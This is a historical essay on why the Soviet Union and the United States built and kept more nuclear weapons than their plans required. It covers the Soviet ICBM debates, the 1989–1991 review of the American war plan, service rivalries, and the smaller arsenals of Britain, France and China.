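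Illarionov thought the compromise had done great harm to the economy, and he blamed Brezhnev, who did not want to quarrel with his closest friends. But the compromise produced fewer warheads than Grechko's choice, the SS-19, would have. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 360 SS-19s and 140 SS-17s in 1985, with 2,720 warheads between them. The same 500 missiles would have carried 3,000 warheads if all had been SS-19s and 2,000 if all had been SS-17s.

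The officers wanted the missile with more warheads and the industry's patron wanted the one with fewer, so the two sides did not divide neatly into manufacturers seeking business and soldiers seeking to save money. Ustinov's side did have connections to Yangel's missile, since the VPK's chairman had once run the factory complex in Dnepropetrovsk where Yangel worked. But Afanas'ev's factories would have had work whichever missile won, and Keldysh had no factory to protect. The industry's interests better explain why nobody wanted to disappoint either design bureau than why people took the positions they did.

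### Grechko's resistance

Grechko, a former cavalry officer, was minister of defense from 1967 until his death in 1976. He believed the Soviet Union should strike first if war seemed imminent, and should have enough missiles to hit every important target. He distrusted any plan to absorb an attack and then reply, because it reminded him of the German invasion. According to Mozzhorin, he said that the country would not repeat the mistakes of 1941 and "sit and wait until we are hit over the head."

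He acted on these beliefs even when other leaders disagreed. Hines's witnesses said that he canceled a mobile missile, blocked stronger silos and disbanded a technical committee that had supported mobile missiles. He signed the Yalta decision but then delayed the parts he disliked, and meanwhile the country accumulated large numbers of vulnerable missiles. By Feaver's definition this was shirking, even if his beliefs were sincere.

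Self-interest does not explain Grechko's conduct well. A minister who wanted a bigger budget would have asked for stronger silos and mobile launchers as well as more missiles. Grechko rejected the silos and mobile launchers because he thought they wasted money that could buy weapons.

Grechko's opponents may have exaggerated his power. Podvig found that the Soviet Union began developing a truck-mobile ICBM in 1969, when Grechko was defense minister, so he cannot have stopped all such work. In 1985, nine years after his death, 41 percent of the silos could still withstand no more than 150 psi. The delays after he died must have had other causes, perhaps including the expense of rebuilding hundreds of silos.

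### Fear of an American first strike

Almost everyone Hines interviewed on the Soviet side had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. They pointed to the accuracy of American missiles, which mattered most for destroying weapons still in their silos, and to the American refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first. Soviet analysts also thought American silos were too weak to survive an attack, and concluded that the missiles in them must be meant for a first strike. American analysts were drawing similar conclusions about Soviet missiles.

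Soviet leaders expected such a strike to be devastating. During a 1972 exercise, officers told them that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). When Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles, he trembled and asked Grechko whether it was definitely only an exercise.

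An honest planner who expected an all-out American strike might have wanted a very large force. Kalashnikov calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after such a strike. One research institute put the figure at 6 percent and another at 10 percent. A government that wanted to be sure of launching 100 missiles in reply would need 1,000 by the highest estimate and 5,000 by the lowest.

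But Kalashnikov thought the main problem was communications, which more missiles would not have solved. The armed forces had a single military cable between Moscow and the Far East, and its failure would affect every missile that depended on it. He said the Soviet lead in launchers therefore gave the country no real advantage. He also recalled that the minister responsible for electronics had resisted better communications equipment, so in this case the industry opposed something that might have made a smaller force sufficient.

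Hines found that the Soviet leadership also sought strategic superiority, not just the ability to retaliate, because it regarded the nuclear balance as unstable and felt safe only if it was ahead. Anyone who took that goal seriously could have kept requesting missiles in good faith for as long as the United States was improving its own.

### When the principal stopped working

Brezhnev's health declined badly in the mid-1970s. Gregorii Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, thought Brezhnev was last more or less able to lead a delegation in 1974. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, later chief of the General Staff, said that Brezhnev stopped working altogether in 1976, after a serious illness, but remained in office for another six years. In a joint memoir that Hines quotes, they describe Politburo meetings at which elderly members approved decisions without discussing them and spent much of their time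 complimenting the chairman.

Brezhnev's absence through illness gave the industry a great deal of slack, since nobody above Ustinov could refuse him. This helps to explain why nobody stopped the missile programs, but it doesn't explain why they started. Brezhnev was well enough to chair the Yalta meeting years earlier, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had begun to develop all three of the multiple-warhead ICBMs that it deployed in the 1970s.

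Even when he was healthy, Brezhnev avoided decisions that would offend an important group. His predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev, had often canceled weapons at an early stage, and in 1959 and 1960 he cut back artillery and surface ships. Industry could also lose under Brezhnev if an adviser he relied on objected. Kornienko credited one such adviser, Keldysh, with stopping a plan to compete with the United States in large-scale missile defense. Krasner's argument about American presidents seems to apply to Brezhnev too, because he had the authority to restrain the industry and mostly chose not to use it.

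### What the records show, and what Americans inferred

According to Podvig's records, Soviet leaders planned during the arguments of the late 1960s and early 1970s to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. The missiles in his list for 1985 add up to about 6,450 warheads.

So the deployed force was almost exactly as large as the leadership had planned, despite all the surplus missiles in storage. But the people who drew up Soviet plans often had a stake in them, as Ustinov did at Yalta, so a force that matched the plan may not show faithful service. Podvig thinks the government approved three multiple-warhead missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. The ICBM force also held only about one in seven Soviet warheads, and Hines's witnesses, who were mostly generals and missile specialists,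 said much less about the rest.

American intelligence agencies underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, then overestimated its quality and future size.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the improved missiles deployed from 1979, meters | 220–280 | 350–430 |
| Strength of the hardest silos, psi | 5,000 or more | 1,500 |
| ICBM warheads in the late 1980s | about 10,000 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

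The accuracy figures give the distance from the target within which half the warheads would land. If *C* is this distance and *L* is the greatest distance at which a warhead can still destroy a silo, the warhead's chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5^((*L*/*C*)²). The table below uses an invented value of 300 meters for *L* and assumes that every missile works.

| Accuracy, meters | Chance with one warhead | Chance with two |
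|---|---|---|
| 250 | 63% | 86% |
| 400 | 32% | 54% |
| 700 | 12% | 22% |

The first row is close to the American estimate for the improved missiles, and the second is close to their tested accuracy. The third matches the earlier versions of the SS-17 and SS-18, which entered service in the mid-1970s. In this example, the American error makes a force that would leave nearly half the silos standing appear to leave only about one in seven.

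Errors like this led to American fears of a "window of vulnerability" in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Critics of arms control argued that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. An American president would still have submarines and bombers, they argued, but might not dare to use them against Soviet cities, because the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities. The danger would last until new American missiles were ready in the mid to late 1980s. The fear helped win support for the MX, an accurate new American ICBM with multiple warheads.

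In 1981 American intelligence estimated that Soviet missiles could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force. Podvig calculates that they barely reached that level in 1991. He also finds that the Soviet Union put far more effort into surviving an attack than into improving accuracy. It strengthened some silos, protected missile electronics against radiation, developed mobile missiles and built an early-warning system. In the late 1970s it considered deploying much more accurate guided warheads but decided against it.

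The Americans had misread Soviet intentions partly because they assumed that the Soviet military had chosen the weapons it received. According to Hines, American analysts took the fact that the Soviet Union had more missiles than silos as evidence that its generals planned to reload and fight a long war. Hines thought that many of the spare missiles had been built to keep a factory busy.

Their suspicions had some basis. Grechko had wanted a force that could strike first. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of Mozzhorin's institute, told Hines in 1993 that the basic Soviet position had been to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable people did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack. Other witnesses flatly denied that this was the position. The analysts mistook one side of a Soviet argument for the settled plan of the whole government.

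### How far to trust the witnesses

Many of the people who blamed industry had their own reasons for blaming it. Officers had lost arguments to the VPK for years, and the Soviet Union's economic collapse made military spending embarrassing for everyone who had been involved in it. In May 1991, Petr Lapunov, a General Staff colonel, told Hines that the army had received thousands of tanks it had neither ordered nor needed. At the time, the Defense Ministry was trying to take control of weapons procurement from industry. Liuboshits published his article on surplus missiles two months later.

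The testimony of industry's own officials is more convincing because they were criticizing institutions they had served, although those institutions had few defenders by the time they spoke. Kataev and Strogonov had worked for the department that promoted arms production, and both described it as wasteful. Vladimir Rubanov, a former official of the Aviation Ministry, called the Defense Council an instrument of the VPK.

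The witnesses were also less independent of one another than one might assume from their number. Surikov headed a Moscow research institute that recorded several of the interviews, and he and Kataev helped Hines arrange others. Podvig's figures come mainly from Kataev's papers, so Podvig can't provide an entirely separate check on Kataev's view of who was to blame. Relying on those papers matters little for test results and lists of silos, which officials compiled for their own use at the time. The account of the Yalta meeting depends heavily on Illarionov, who worked for Ustinov for almost twenty years and had a low opinion of Grechko.

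Hines was not neutral either. In the 1980s he had argued with American analysts who believed that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and he thought they had kept his findings from senior commanders. Tracing the missiles to factories rather than war plans would help prove those analysts wrong. He acknowledged this history and the weaknesses of old men's memories, which he could not check against the Soviet archives because almost everything after 1963 was still closed to him.

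According to Burr and Savranskaya, Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and sponsored the study, was not persuaded that industry had determined the size of the Soviet force. They don't give his reasons, so his doubt is grounds for caution but doesn't refute the claim. He may have been right about the number of deployed ICBMs, which followed a plan approved by the Soviet leadership. The case for industry's influence is much stronger on surplus production and the variety of missiles.

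### Would it have happened anyway?

Hines argued that the Soviet build-up would most likely have continued at the same pace whether or not the United States added to its own nuclear forces. James Schlesinger, a former American secretary of defense, told him that the Soviet Union probably would not have cut back if the United States had. According to Marshall, Harold Brown, another former secretary of defense, had expected the Soviet build-up to continue even if American modernization stopped.

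The later part of the build-up fits this claim well. The United States developed the MX and a more accurate submarine missile, and never ratified the 1979 arms control treaty. Yet in 1985 the Soviet Union had about as many ICBM warheads as it had planned more than a decade earlier. Podvig concludes that internal inertia drove the program and that internal limits, more than treaties, kept it from growing further. American restraint might therefore not have brought the Soviet total below the plan.

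The claim is weaker for the years in which the Soviet Union made the plan. Hines distinguishes between the number of Soviet weapons, which he thinks depended on industry, and their technology, which mostly followed the American lead. But the number of ICBM warheads also depended on technology. Excluding some older missiles, the Soviet Union had about 1,250 ICBMs in 1970, with one warhead each. By 1985 it had about 1,400, only 11 percent more, but five times as many warheads. Nearly all the growth in warheads came from putting several on one missile, which Hines lists among the technologies the Soviet Union copied from the United States.

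Other decisions also began as responses to the United States. Illarionov said that the two missiles at Yalta were meant to counter a new version of Minuteman, and Kravets gave Minuteman as the reason for developing mobile missiles. Schlesinger thought that the Cuban missile crisis had spurred the whole build-up. A leadership that wanted superiority would also have had to measure its forces against American ones.

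Even Kataev, who said so much about the industry's appetite, thought it also took account of American actions. He believed that if Grechko had not delayed the mobile missiles, the United States would probably not have invested in the MX, since accurate warheads are of little use against missiles that can move. The Soviet Union would then not have needed the further weapons it built in reply.

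## The review of the American target list, 1989–1991

The Soviet officials who bought too many missiles generally knew they were doing so, but American presidents knew much less about their own nuclear war plan, the SIOP. Between 1974 and 1981, three presidents signed orders to change the plan, and the staff in Omaha that wrote it followed those orders loosely or not at all. Civilians from the Pentagon reviewed the plan target by target only after Dick Cheney became secretary of defense in 1989. They cut the number of strategic weapons the plan called for roughly in half.

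### From the White House to Omaha

*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) describes how a president's orders for nuclear war reach the planners. The president signs a statement of goals, and the secretary of defense turns it into an employment policy that sets out attack options and types of target. The Joint Chiefs expand the policy into an annex of about 250 pages, with rules on targeting and damage. Planners in Omaha then choose the aim points and assign the weapons. A former deputy director of the planning staff wrote that it is "in the implementation that the true strategy evolves."

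President Nixon wanted alternatives to an all-out attack, and in January 1974 his National Security Decision Memorandum 242 called for options limited in level, scope and duration. A few months later, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger signed the employment policy that was supposed to produce them. But the plan that took effect in early 1976 contained no limited strikes, according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020). When Jimmy Carter took office in 1977, his national security adviser learned that the Chiefs had created only a few limited options.

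Carter tried again in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59. It called for a wide range of planned attacks, with most of the first response aimed at military and control targets. It also called for "withholds", which would let a president spare certain kinds of target. President Reagan kept these features in National Security Decision Directive 13 in 1981. Nobody had the job of checking that the planners complied. Burr writes that the attacks would have destroyed cities even with the withholds meant to spare them, and that all the attack options were still large.

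Reagan received his first full briefing on the plan in February 1982. The outline listed choices that military leaders had dismissed, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. In practice, he could not exempt certain targets, such as capital cities. Launching missiles while under attack was supposedly his decision, but it had become almost automatic. The Archive cites Feaver's observation that secrecy around targeting hid "serious errors or deviations from national strategy."

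The planners were ignoring the parts of their orders that called for restraint, but other parts were so demanding that even a perfectly obedient staff would have needed a great many weapons. Schlesinger's policy required moderate damage to about 70 percent of the economic base that supported the Soviet or Chinese war effort, and allowed a damage expectancy of 90 percent or more. Reagan's first secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, wanted forces that could prevail in a long nuclear war, destroy the Soviet leadership and still keep a reserve.

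### How the planners defined a limited attack

Franklin Miller, the director of strategic policy in the secretary of defense's office, began to notice the gap between orders and plans in the early 1980s. By 1986 he had assembled a group of analysts and obtained targeting data that civilians had not been able to see before. Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb* describes what they found, and Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!* excerpts the book at length.

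Every secretary of defense since McNamara had ordered an option that spared cities. The planners' version exempted only 24 "urban areas", each defined as a circle containing 95 percent of a city's residents. Factories, military facilities and government buildings often stood outside the circle, so planners could still aim at them. The planners also still counted only blast effects, which made the attack look less deadly than it would have been.

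The smallest "limited" attack used nearly 1,000 missiles. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told Miller that Soviet radar could distinguish only about 200 at once, so a limited attack would have looked like an unlimited one. Every limited option also used land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. Kaplan says this was because the commanders of each force had all demanded a part. Because the bombers would arrive hours after the missiles, the attack would also have lasted much longer than it needed to.

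Sharing out the targets is good evidence of organizational self-interest, since it protected each force's role at the expense of the president's stated purpose. The definition of an urban area is harder to interpret. It let planners keep their targets while appearing to obey, but they may also have sincerely believed that sparing cities was a bad way to fight. By Feaver's definition they were shirking in either case.

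With Weinberger's support, Miller's group wrote new guidance that called for smaller attacks and a real option to spare cities. McKinzie and colleagues cite a report of about 65 limited options that used between 2 and 120 warheads each. If the report describes the plan after Miller's changes, the planners eventually followed the guidance. A change of goals cannot explain this correction, because presidents had been asking for such options since 1974 and the Cold War was still going on when the group wrote the guidance. The correction did little to reduce the total number of weapons.

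### Counting the weapons

That reduction came under Cheney, who told Miller to find out what the plan contained. Officers on the Joint Staff in Washington resisted fiercely. Miller's best source was a lieutenant colonel from the Omaha staff, whom SAC was suspected of sending partly to watch him. The officer gave Miller the Blue Book, a thick manual with the formulas for matching weapons to targets, which allowed Miller's office to check the planners' reasoning as well as their target list.

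Gil Klinger, who worked for Miller, led much of the detailed work. Kaplan reports these examples:

| Target | Weapons assigned | What the reviewers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber base at Tiksi, in the Arctic | 17 | Bombers would use it only after their attacks, and weather closed it for more than half the year |
| Missile defense site near Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport | 69 | The rules required near-certain destruction |
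| Soviet transportation network | 725 | Planners had chosen railroad yards and bridges by size, even if the military did not use them |
| All targets within 50 miles of Moscow | 689 | The areas of destruction overlapped heavily |

The Moscow total is high even for a capital with many military targets. A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 7,850 square miles, so there was one weapon for every 11 square miles. A 300-kiloton weapon would flatten wooden houses over about twice that area, and many of these weapons were larger than a megaton. Some of the targets were bunkers that only a close hit could destroy, but that can't account for all the overlap. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* gives the example of a factory, a railroad yard and the Defense Ministry's headquarters. They were close enough together for one weapon to destroy all three, but the planners had assigned weapons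 to each. The planners were supposed to group neighboring targets, as their predecessors had done in 1960.

Some of the excess was deliberate. The plan targeted Soviet tanks, the factory that made them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed the ore, and the mine. When Klinger asked why, an officer told him that the Soviets could rebuild if any part of the chain survived. Klinger thought this absurd, because thousands of other weapons would already have wrecked the country. But under Schlesinger's policy, planners were supposed to destroy the resources that the Soviet Union would need to recover, and an officer who took that literally would have targeted the mine.

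The missile defense site near Sheremetyevo is an even clearer case. After months of cutting, the reviewers still had 69 weapons aimed at it. The guidance required near-certain destruction, and SAC's intelligence officers thought each interceptor had a high chance of stopping a warhead. In a hypothetical case where each warhead has a 5 percent chance of getting through, planners need 59 for a 95 percent chance that at least one arrives. If each has a 50 percent chance, they need only five. Western inspectors later found that the real system could not have stopped a single warhead. The planners' arithmetic may have been sound, but it was based on bad intelligence and a demanding order.

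### A plan based on supply

Klinger eventually asked the planners how they determined the number of weapons they needed. An officer replied that they didn't. The planning staff was not allowed to set requirements, or even to analyze whether an attack of a given size would be militarily effective. They took the weapons they had and aimed them at the targets on the list.

According to Kaplan, this rule dated from the Navy's dispute with SAC over the 1960 plan. The Navy had protected itself by preventing the joint staff from calculating how many weapons were enough. The rule makes it unfair to accuse the planners of inflating a requirement, since calculating one was not their job. It also means the war plan was poor evidence that the United States needed all the weapons in it.

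McKinzie and colleagues report that the Joint Chiefs based the size of the active arsenal on whether it could carry out the nuclear war plan's attack options. If planners have already assigned every available weapon to a target, any reduction will leave some targets uncovered, so the existing force will always appear barely large enough. In the 1990s, Pentagon planners told the Clinton administration that they could not meet their instructions with 2,500 warheads, and Clinton changed the instructions.

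SAC could also make its case outside the war plan, and in 1991 it produced its own study of future forces, known as Phoenix. Its successor, Strategic Command, built on Phoenix in a 1993 study that largely determined the outcome of the Pentagon's 1994 nuclear review, according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001). The civilians had ended SAC's monopoly on information about the old plan, but the officers who operated the weapons still did much of the analysis of how many to keep.

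### Butler's review

General Lee Butler, a career Air Force officer, led part of the correction. By 1990 he was the director of plans and policy for the Joint Chiefs, responsible for passing the guidance on to Omaha. He found that the war plan neither followed the president's instructions nor fitted NATO's plan. In many cases, American and allied pilots would have risked their lives to attack targets that American missiles had already destroyed, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *On Serendipity, Enlightened Leadership and Persistence*, a review of his memoirs. Burr credits Miller's group with new guidance to stop this duplication. Both men worked on the same problem, and each account gives much of the credit to its own subject.

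Butler took command of SAC on January 25, 1991, and asked for the plan in his first week, according to a book passage quoted in the blog post *Nuclear Targeting Strategy* (Capitalist Imperialist Pig, 2017). He also became director of the planning staff, so he could order the planners to explain their work, which Miller had needed years to get access to. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Butler recalls going down to the underground targeting room and being "absolutely horrified to learn that it encompassed 12,500 targets."

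McKinzie and colleagues give the same figure for the end of the Cold War. They put the list at about 16,000 targets in 1985, so it had shrunk by more than a fifth before Butler's review. A single attack would not necessarily have hit all of these potential targets. By 2001, the list had fallen to about 2,500, according to the group's sources.

Butler concluded that presidents understood the plan only superficially. Military briefers reduced about a million lines of computer code to 60 to 100 slides and presented them in about an hour to the few officials allowed to see them. Butler called it "Alice-in-Wonderland stuff." Congress knew even less. Senator Dale Bumpers complained to Cheney during budget hearings that his committee could not choose among strategic weapons without knowing what the plan contained.

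Butler later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, which probably affected how he described his old job. But he had supported large changes while still in uniform, recommending that the bombers be taken off alert and presiding over the end of SAC in 1992. An officer devoted to his organization's survival would hardly have done that, although he then became the first head of Strategic Command, which also controlled the Navy's missile submarines.

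### Slack or changed goals?

Kaplan describes two rounds of cuts. In the first, the reviewers applied the policy documents already in force and reduced the requirement from about 12,000 strategic weapons to 5,888. In the second, they reduced it to 3,500 by removing the targets in Eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union no longer controlled the governments. His earlier article *Rethinking Nuclear Policy* cites Butler's memoir for a starting figure of 10,000, which would make the first round a smaller share of the total cut.

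| Starting requirement | First round | Second round | First round's share of the total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 6,112 | 2,388 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 4,112 | 2,388 | 63% |

On either figure, most of the reduction came before the reviewers took Eastern Europe off the list, which suggests that slack or poor translation of orders accounted for more of the excess than the old goals did. The second round may also include some slack. Eastern Europe had only hundreds of targets, mainly air defenses that bombers would have had to pass, so removing them would have saved nearly 2,400 weapons only if planners had assigned several to each. But 3,500 was also the ceiling in the 1993 START II treaty with Russia, so diplomacy may have influenced the final number as much as target analysis did.

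The order of the cuts separates the two causes more neatly than the dates do. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, during Cheney's first year at the Pentagon, and officials may have become more willing to call a target unnecessary as the Soviet threat faded. Klinger's view of the tank factories was partly a judgment about what a nuclear war should achieve. Some of the first-round cuts could therefore have reflected an unwritten change of goals. But the civilians still thought 5,888 was too many and accepted it as a compromise, so the first round may also understate the slack.

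Much of this evidence comes from people who took part in the review. Burr relies on Miller's contribution to Butler's memoir, and the book reviews that repeat the Moscow figure take it from Kaplan. Most of the plan is still secret. The failure to create limited options is better established, because Carter's advisers complained about it in 1977, before Miller had a reform to defend.

The officers' reactions do not suggest a coordinated effort to justify more weapons. Even on the planning staff, few people had known how large the excess was. Members of the Joint Staff who had tried to keep Miller out were stunned to learn how much SAC had withheld from them. The planning staff cooperated with the second round, and Strategic Command later accepted the removal of multiple warheads from land-based missiles, partly because the review had shown it had more weapons than it needed. Many Army and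 Navy commanders were glad to give up their short-range nuclear weapons, which they considered a burden.

Access to information was not enough to produce the cuts, nor was it in the later cases that Friend and Weiner studied. Miller had the targeting data by 1986, but he needed Cheney's backing for the full review. Earlier secretaries of defense could have sent their own analysts to Omaha. Cheney's success suggests that the planners' secrecy had lasted partly because his predecessors had not insisted on access.

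As in 1960, the planners were finding targets for weapons that already existed, so the review is better evidence of why the United States kept so many weapons than of why it built them. The plan also covered only strategic weapons, which made up at most about 12,000 of the 19,008 warheads in the American stockpile in 1991. Most of the short-range weapons that President George H. W. Bush withdrew that September had never depended on the target list drawn up in Omaha.

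## The same question across services and countries

The commanders who each demanded a part in every limited attack were protecting their own forces. If the same motive decided which weapons the United States bought, a pattern should appear over many years and in several services. It should also appear in other nuclear countries, since they too had generals, laboratories and arms factories.

### Strategies that suited the services

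The American services tended to favor whichever nuclear strategy gave them the most to do. In *The End of Overkill?*, Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) trace this to the budgets of the 1950s. Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear retaliation raised the Air Force's share of military spending from 33 percent in 1954 to 45 percent in 1960, while the Army and Navy's combined share fell from 65 to 51 percent. The Army answered with "flexible response", which called for more limited ways of meeting an attack and, above all, for more troops in Europe. The Navy sought a nuclear bombing role in 1949, then took up finite deterrence once it had the Polaris submarine, which suited that strategy.

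Air Force leaders resisted limited nuclear attacks until 1960. They then began to promote strikes on Soviet forces that would spare cities. Polaris missiles were supposedly too inaccurate for such strikes. This was only a partial change, because Air Force leaders had long talked about disarming the enemy.

The Navy dropped its view that a small submarine force was enough. According to Friedman and colleagues, the Navy and Air Force stopped criticizing each other's weapons in the 1960s and began to argue that the country needed bombers, land-based missiles and submarines together. That looks like a truce between two organizations that had secured their missions, but the Soviet arsenal was also growing quickly, which gave an honest admiral a reason to change his mind. Friedman and his coauthors want the United States to rely on submarines alone, so they have a stake in treating the case for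 the other weapons as an excuse.

### Did the Navy's chiefs favor their own branch?

Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested the influence of such interests statistically. The chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer, normally came from one of three rival branches: aviation, submarines or the surface fleet. If officials push the interests of the organization they come from, an aviator should have bought more aircraft and a submariner more submarines.

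Rhodes chose the Navy because the effect should have been easy to find there. Insiders took the effect for granted, and presidents seldom interfered. He found nothing in Lyndon Johnson's presidential library showing that Johnson ever considered the overall shape of the fleet, though many of its ships were nearing the end of their lives. Civilian control within the Navy was also weak. Fred Korth, Kennedy's secretary of the Navy, compared himself to the driver of a huge truck who discovers that his steering wheel isn't connected to anything.

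| What Rhodes measured | Period | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's share of Navy procurement | Fiscal years 1956–88 | No significant effect of the chief's branch; a steady decline over time |
| Shares of new ship tonnage | Fiscal years 1953–88 | Submariners built fewer surface warships but no more submarines |
| Yearly change in each branch's share of the fleet | 1950–86 | No support for the prediction |

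For the first measure, he tested whether aircraft's share of the budget depended on whether the chief was an aviator, whether he was a submariner, whether the country was at war, and the passage of time. Only the passage of time made a statistically significant difference. The result did not change when he added the previous year's share, in case each budget was based on the last.

Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who led the Navy from 1970 to 1974, wrote in his memoirs that he had corrected his three predecessors' overemphasis on aviation, but procurement figures do not support even this admission of a shift. Aircraft took an average of 34.5 percent of procurement under Zumwalt and 35.5 percent under those three. The average under his immediate predecessor was 31.6 percent, so if anything Zumwalt spent a larger share on aircraft than he did.

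Rhodes concluded that ideas predicted the fleet better than interests did. Many American officers shared the view of Alfred Thayer Mahan, a late-nineteenth-century strategist, that a fleet's main job is to defeat the enemy's fleet. The Navy operated 15 battleships throughout the 1930s and wanted 15 large aircraft carriers in the later Cold War. Officers who inherited this view could sincerely ask for the same fleet whichever branch they came from.

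His test covers 33 annual budgets but only about ten chiefs, so it has less statistical power than the number of budgets suggests. No submariner was chief between 1947 and 1982, so submariners account for just the last five budgets. *I Blame the Navy's Strategic Woes on the Chiefs of Naval Operations*, in War on the Rocks, points out that planning and buying ships takes a decade or more, while a chief serves four years. A chief's preferences might therefore show up in the fleet only after he retired.

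The larger difficulty is that Rhodes studied how the Navy divided its money, while overbuilding is about how much money it had in total. Aviators and submariners could disagree about carriers and still all want a bigger Navy. He also left ballistic missile submarines out of the fleet test because, he argued, the president and senior civilians set their number in consultation with Congress. If he was right, the Navy's chief had the least control over its most important nuclear weapons.

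The Air Force went through a sharper change of leadership. *Rise of the Fighter Generals* (Worden, 1998) traced the careers of the service's four-star generals. Bomber pilots made up 69 percent of those commissioned between 1926 and 1932. In the generation that first fought in Korea, 60 percent of the flyers were fighter pilots, and every chief of staff from 1982 into the 1990s came from fighters. Worden did not test whether this change affected what the service bought, but the dates suggest that it doesn't explain why the American stockpile stopped growing. The stockpile peaked in 1967, when the bomber generation still held most of the top posts.

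Worden's figures also give some support to Rhodes's emphasis on ideas. Before the Second World War, 59 percent of the older generals had attended the Air Corps Tactical School, where instructors taught that bombing could decide wars. These generals learned this years before SAC existed and had a budget to defend.

### The Army's battlefield weapons

The Army's short-range weapons included nuclear artillery shells, demolition charges and the Davy Crockett, a small launcher for use near the front line. In May 1962 McNamara asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for a study of how many such weapons a land battle in Europe would require. The services and the Chiefs reviewed the first report and decided that it gave some idea of the numbers but was not an adequate basis for setting requirements. That December, officials asked for better evidence. A month later Carl Kaysen, the White House adviser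 who had argued for fewer missiles, asked whether longer-range weapons could do the same job.

A second group, working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), answered in April that the short-range weapons were necessary. Four of its eight principal members were Army officers, though an Air Force general led it. The group argued that attacking troops would be constantly moving and close to NATO's own soldiers, so larger missiles would react too slowly and might kill those soldiers.

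The group also found that restraint could raise the number of weapons. Very small warheads would kill far fewer civilians than large ones would, but an army would need more of them. Commanders could manage with fewer if they accepted more damage to towns, or if NATO used nuclear weapons early, before large forces were in close contact. An officer with orders to defend Europe without destroying it could therefore ask in good faith for thousands of small warheads.

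The officers had a serious argument for this kind of weapon, but nothing comparable for the total number. A separate staff worked out the quantities from commanders' requests and from limits on money and nuclear material that officials had already set for 1965. The study's main scenario also assumed that NATO could not stop a conventional invasion. In one of the group's own battles, NATO held its position without nuclear weapons because it had air superiority, although the officers did not follow the fighting far enough to see whether the defense would last. These weaknesses fit McNamara's later complaint that the number of weapons in Europe had come out of the air.

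### How far did each side react to the other?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff group also judged that estimates of the Soviet nuclear stockpile were too inaccurate to use in calculating American requirements. This counts against the popular idea that each country built weapons mainly in response to the other's. McNamara's 1967 description of an "action-reaction phenomenon" is the best-known version of that idea. If he was right, ambitious organizations may have had little effect on how many weapons were built, because even a disinterested staff would have had to respond to the enemy.

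James Schlesinger doubted that rivals behaved so predictably. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), he thought that adversaries had their own values and habits, and that Americans went wrong by expecting them to reason as Americans would. As secretary of defense, he commissioned a secret history of the competition in the summer of 1974, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *US weapons secrets revealed*. Wainstein (1975) describes *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* as one of eight background studies that another team would combine into a single account of both countries.

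The historian Ernest May, the political scientist John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe, a specialist on the Soviet military, completed the *History of the Strategic Arms Competition, 1945–1972* in 1981. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes their conclusion that the facts did not show that either the United States or the Soviet Union had built its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other. May and his colleagues found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected three sweeping explanations: cycles of action and reaction, a fixed Soviet design, and the momentum of science and technology.

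Trachtenberg and colleagues use this conclusion against the claim that American programs start arms races. It also counts against the opposite belief, that the Soviet Union followed its own plan regardless of what the United States did. The conclusion is still consistent with a good deal of reaction, since a government can respond late, indirectly or for several reasons at once.

Soviet air defense shows how hard it is to say what counts as a reaction. Until the early 1960s, the Soviet Union spent more on air defenses than on strategic offensive forces, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). Air defenses were a response to American bombers, even though they didn't match them in kind. They were perhaps a more natural response than building more bombers, since Germany had attacked the Soviet Union from the air in 1941.

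Spending figures have a similar problem. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute calculated in 1969 that Soviet spending on strategic forces had risen to $16–18 billion a year while American spending had fallen to $8–9 billion. Trachtenberg and his coauthors cite this as evidence that American restraint did not lead to Soviet restraint. But the United States had just finished deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the cost of a Soviet program begun in response would have peaked several years later. Arms Control Wonk (2014) defends a narrower version of McNamara's idea, that each side reacted most strongly when missile defenses and multiple warheads were developing together.

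Mutual influence doesn't settle whether the agents were loyal, since news of an enemy program helped conscientious and ambitious planners alike.

### Why Britain, France and China built less

Three other countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, but none built an arsenal on the American or Soviet scale. The recent figures below are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

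| Country | Earlier level | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 500 at its peak in the 1970s | 225 |
| France | About 540 in 1992 | 290 |
| China | Roughly 200–300 until about 2020 | 600 |

The highest figures in the middle column add up to about 1,340 warheads, some 4 percent of the American peak.

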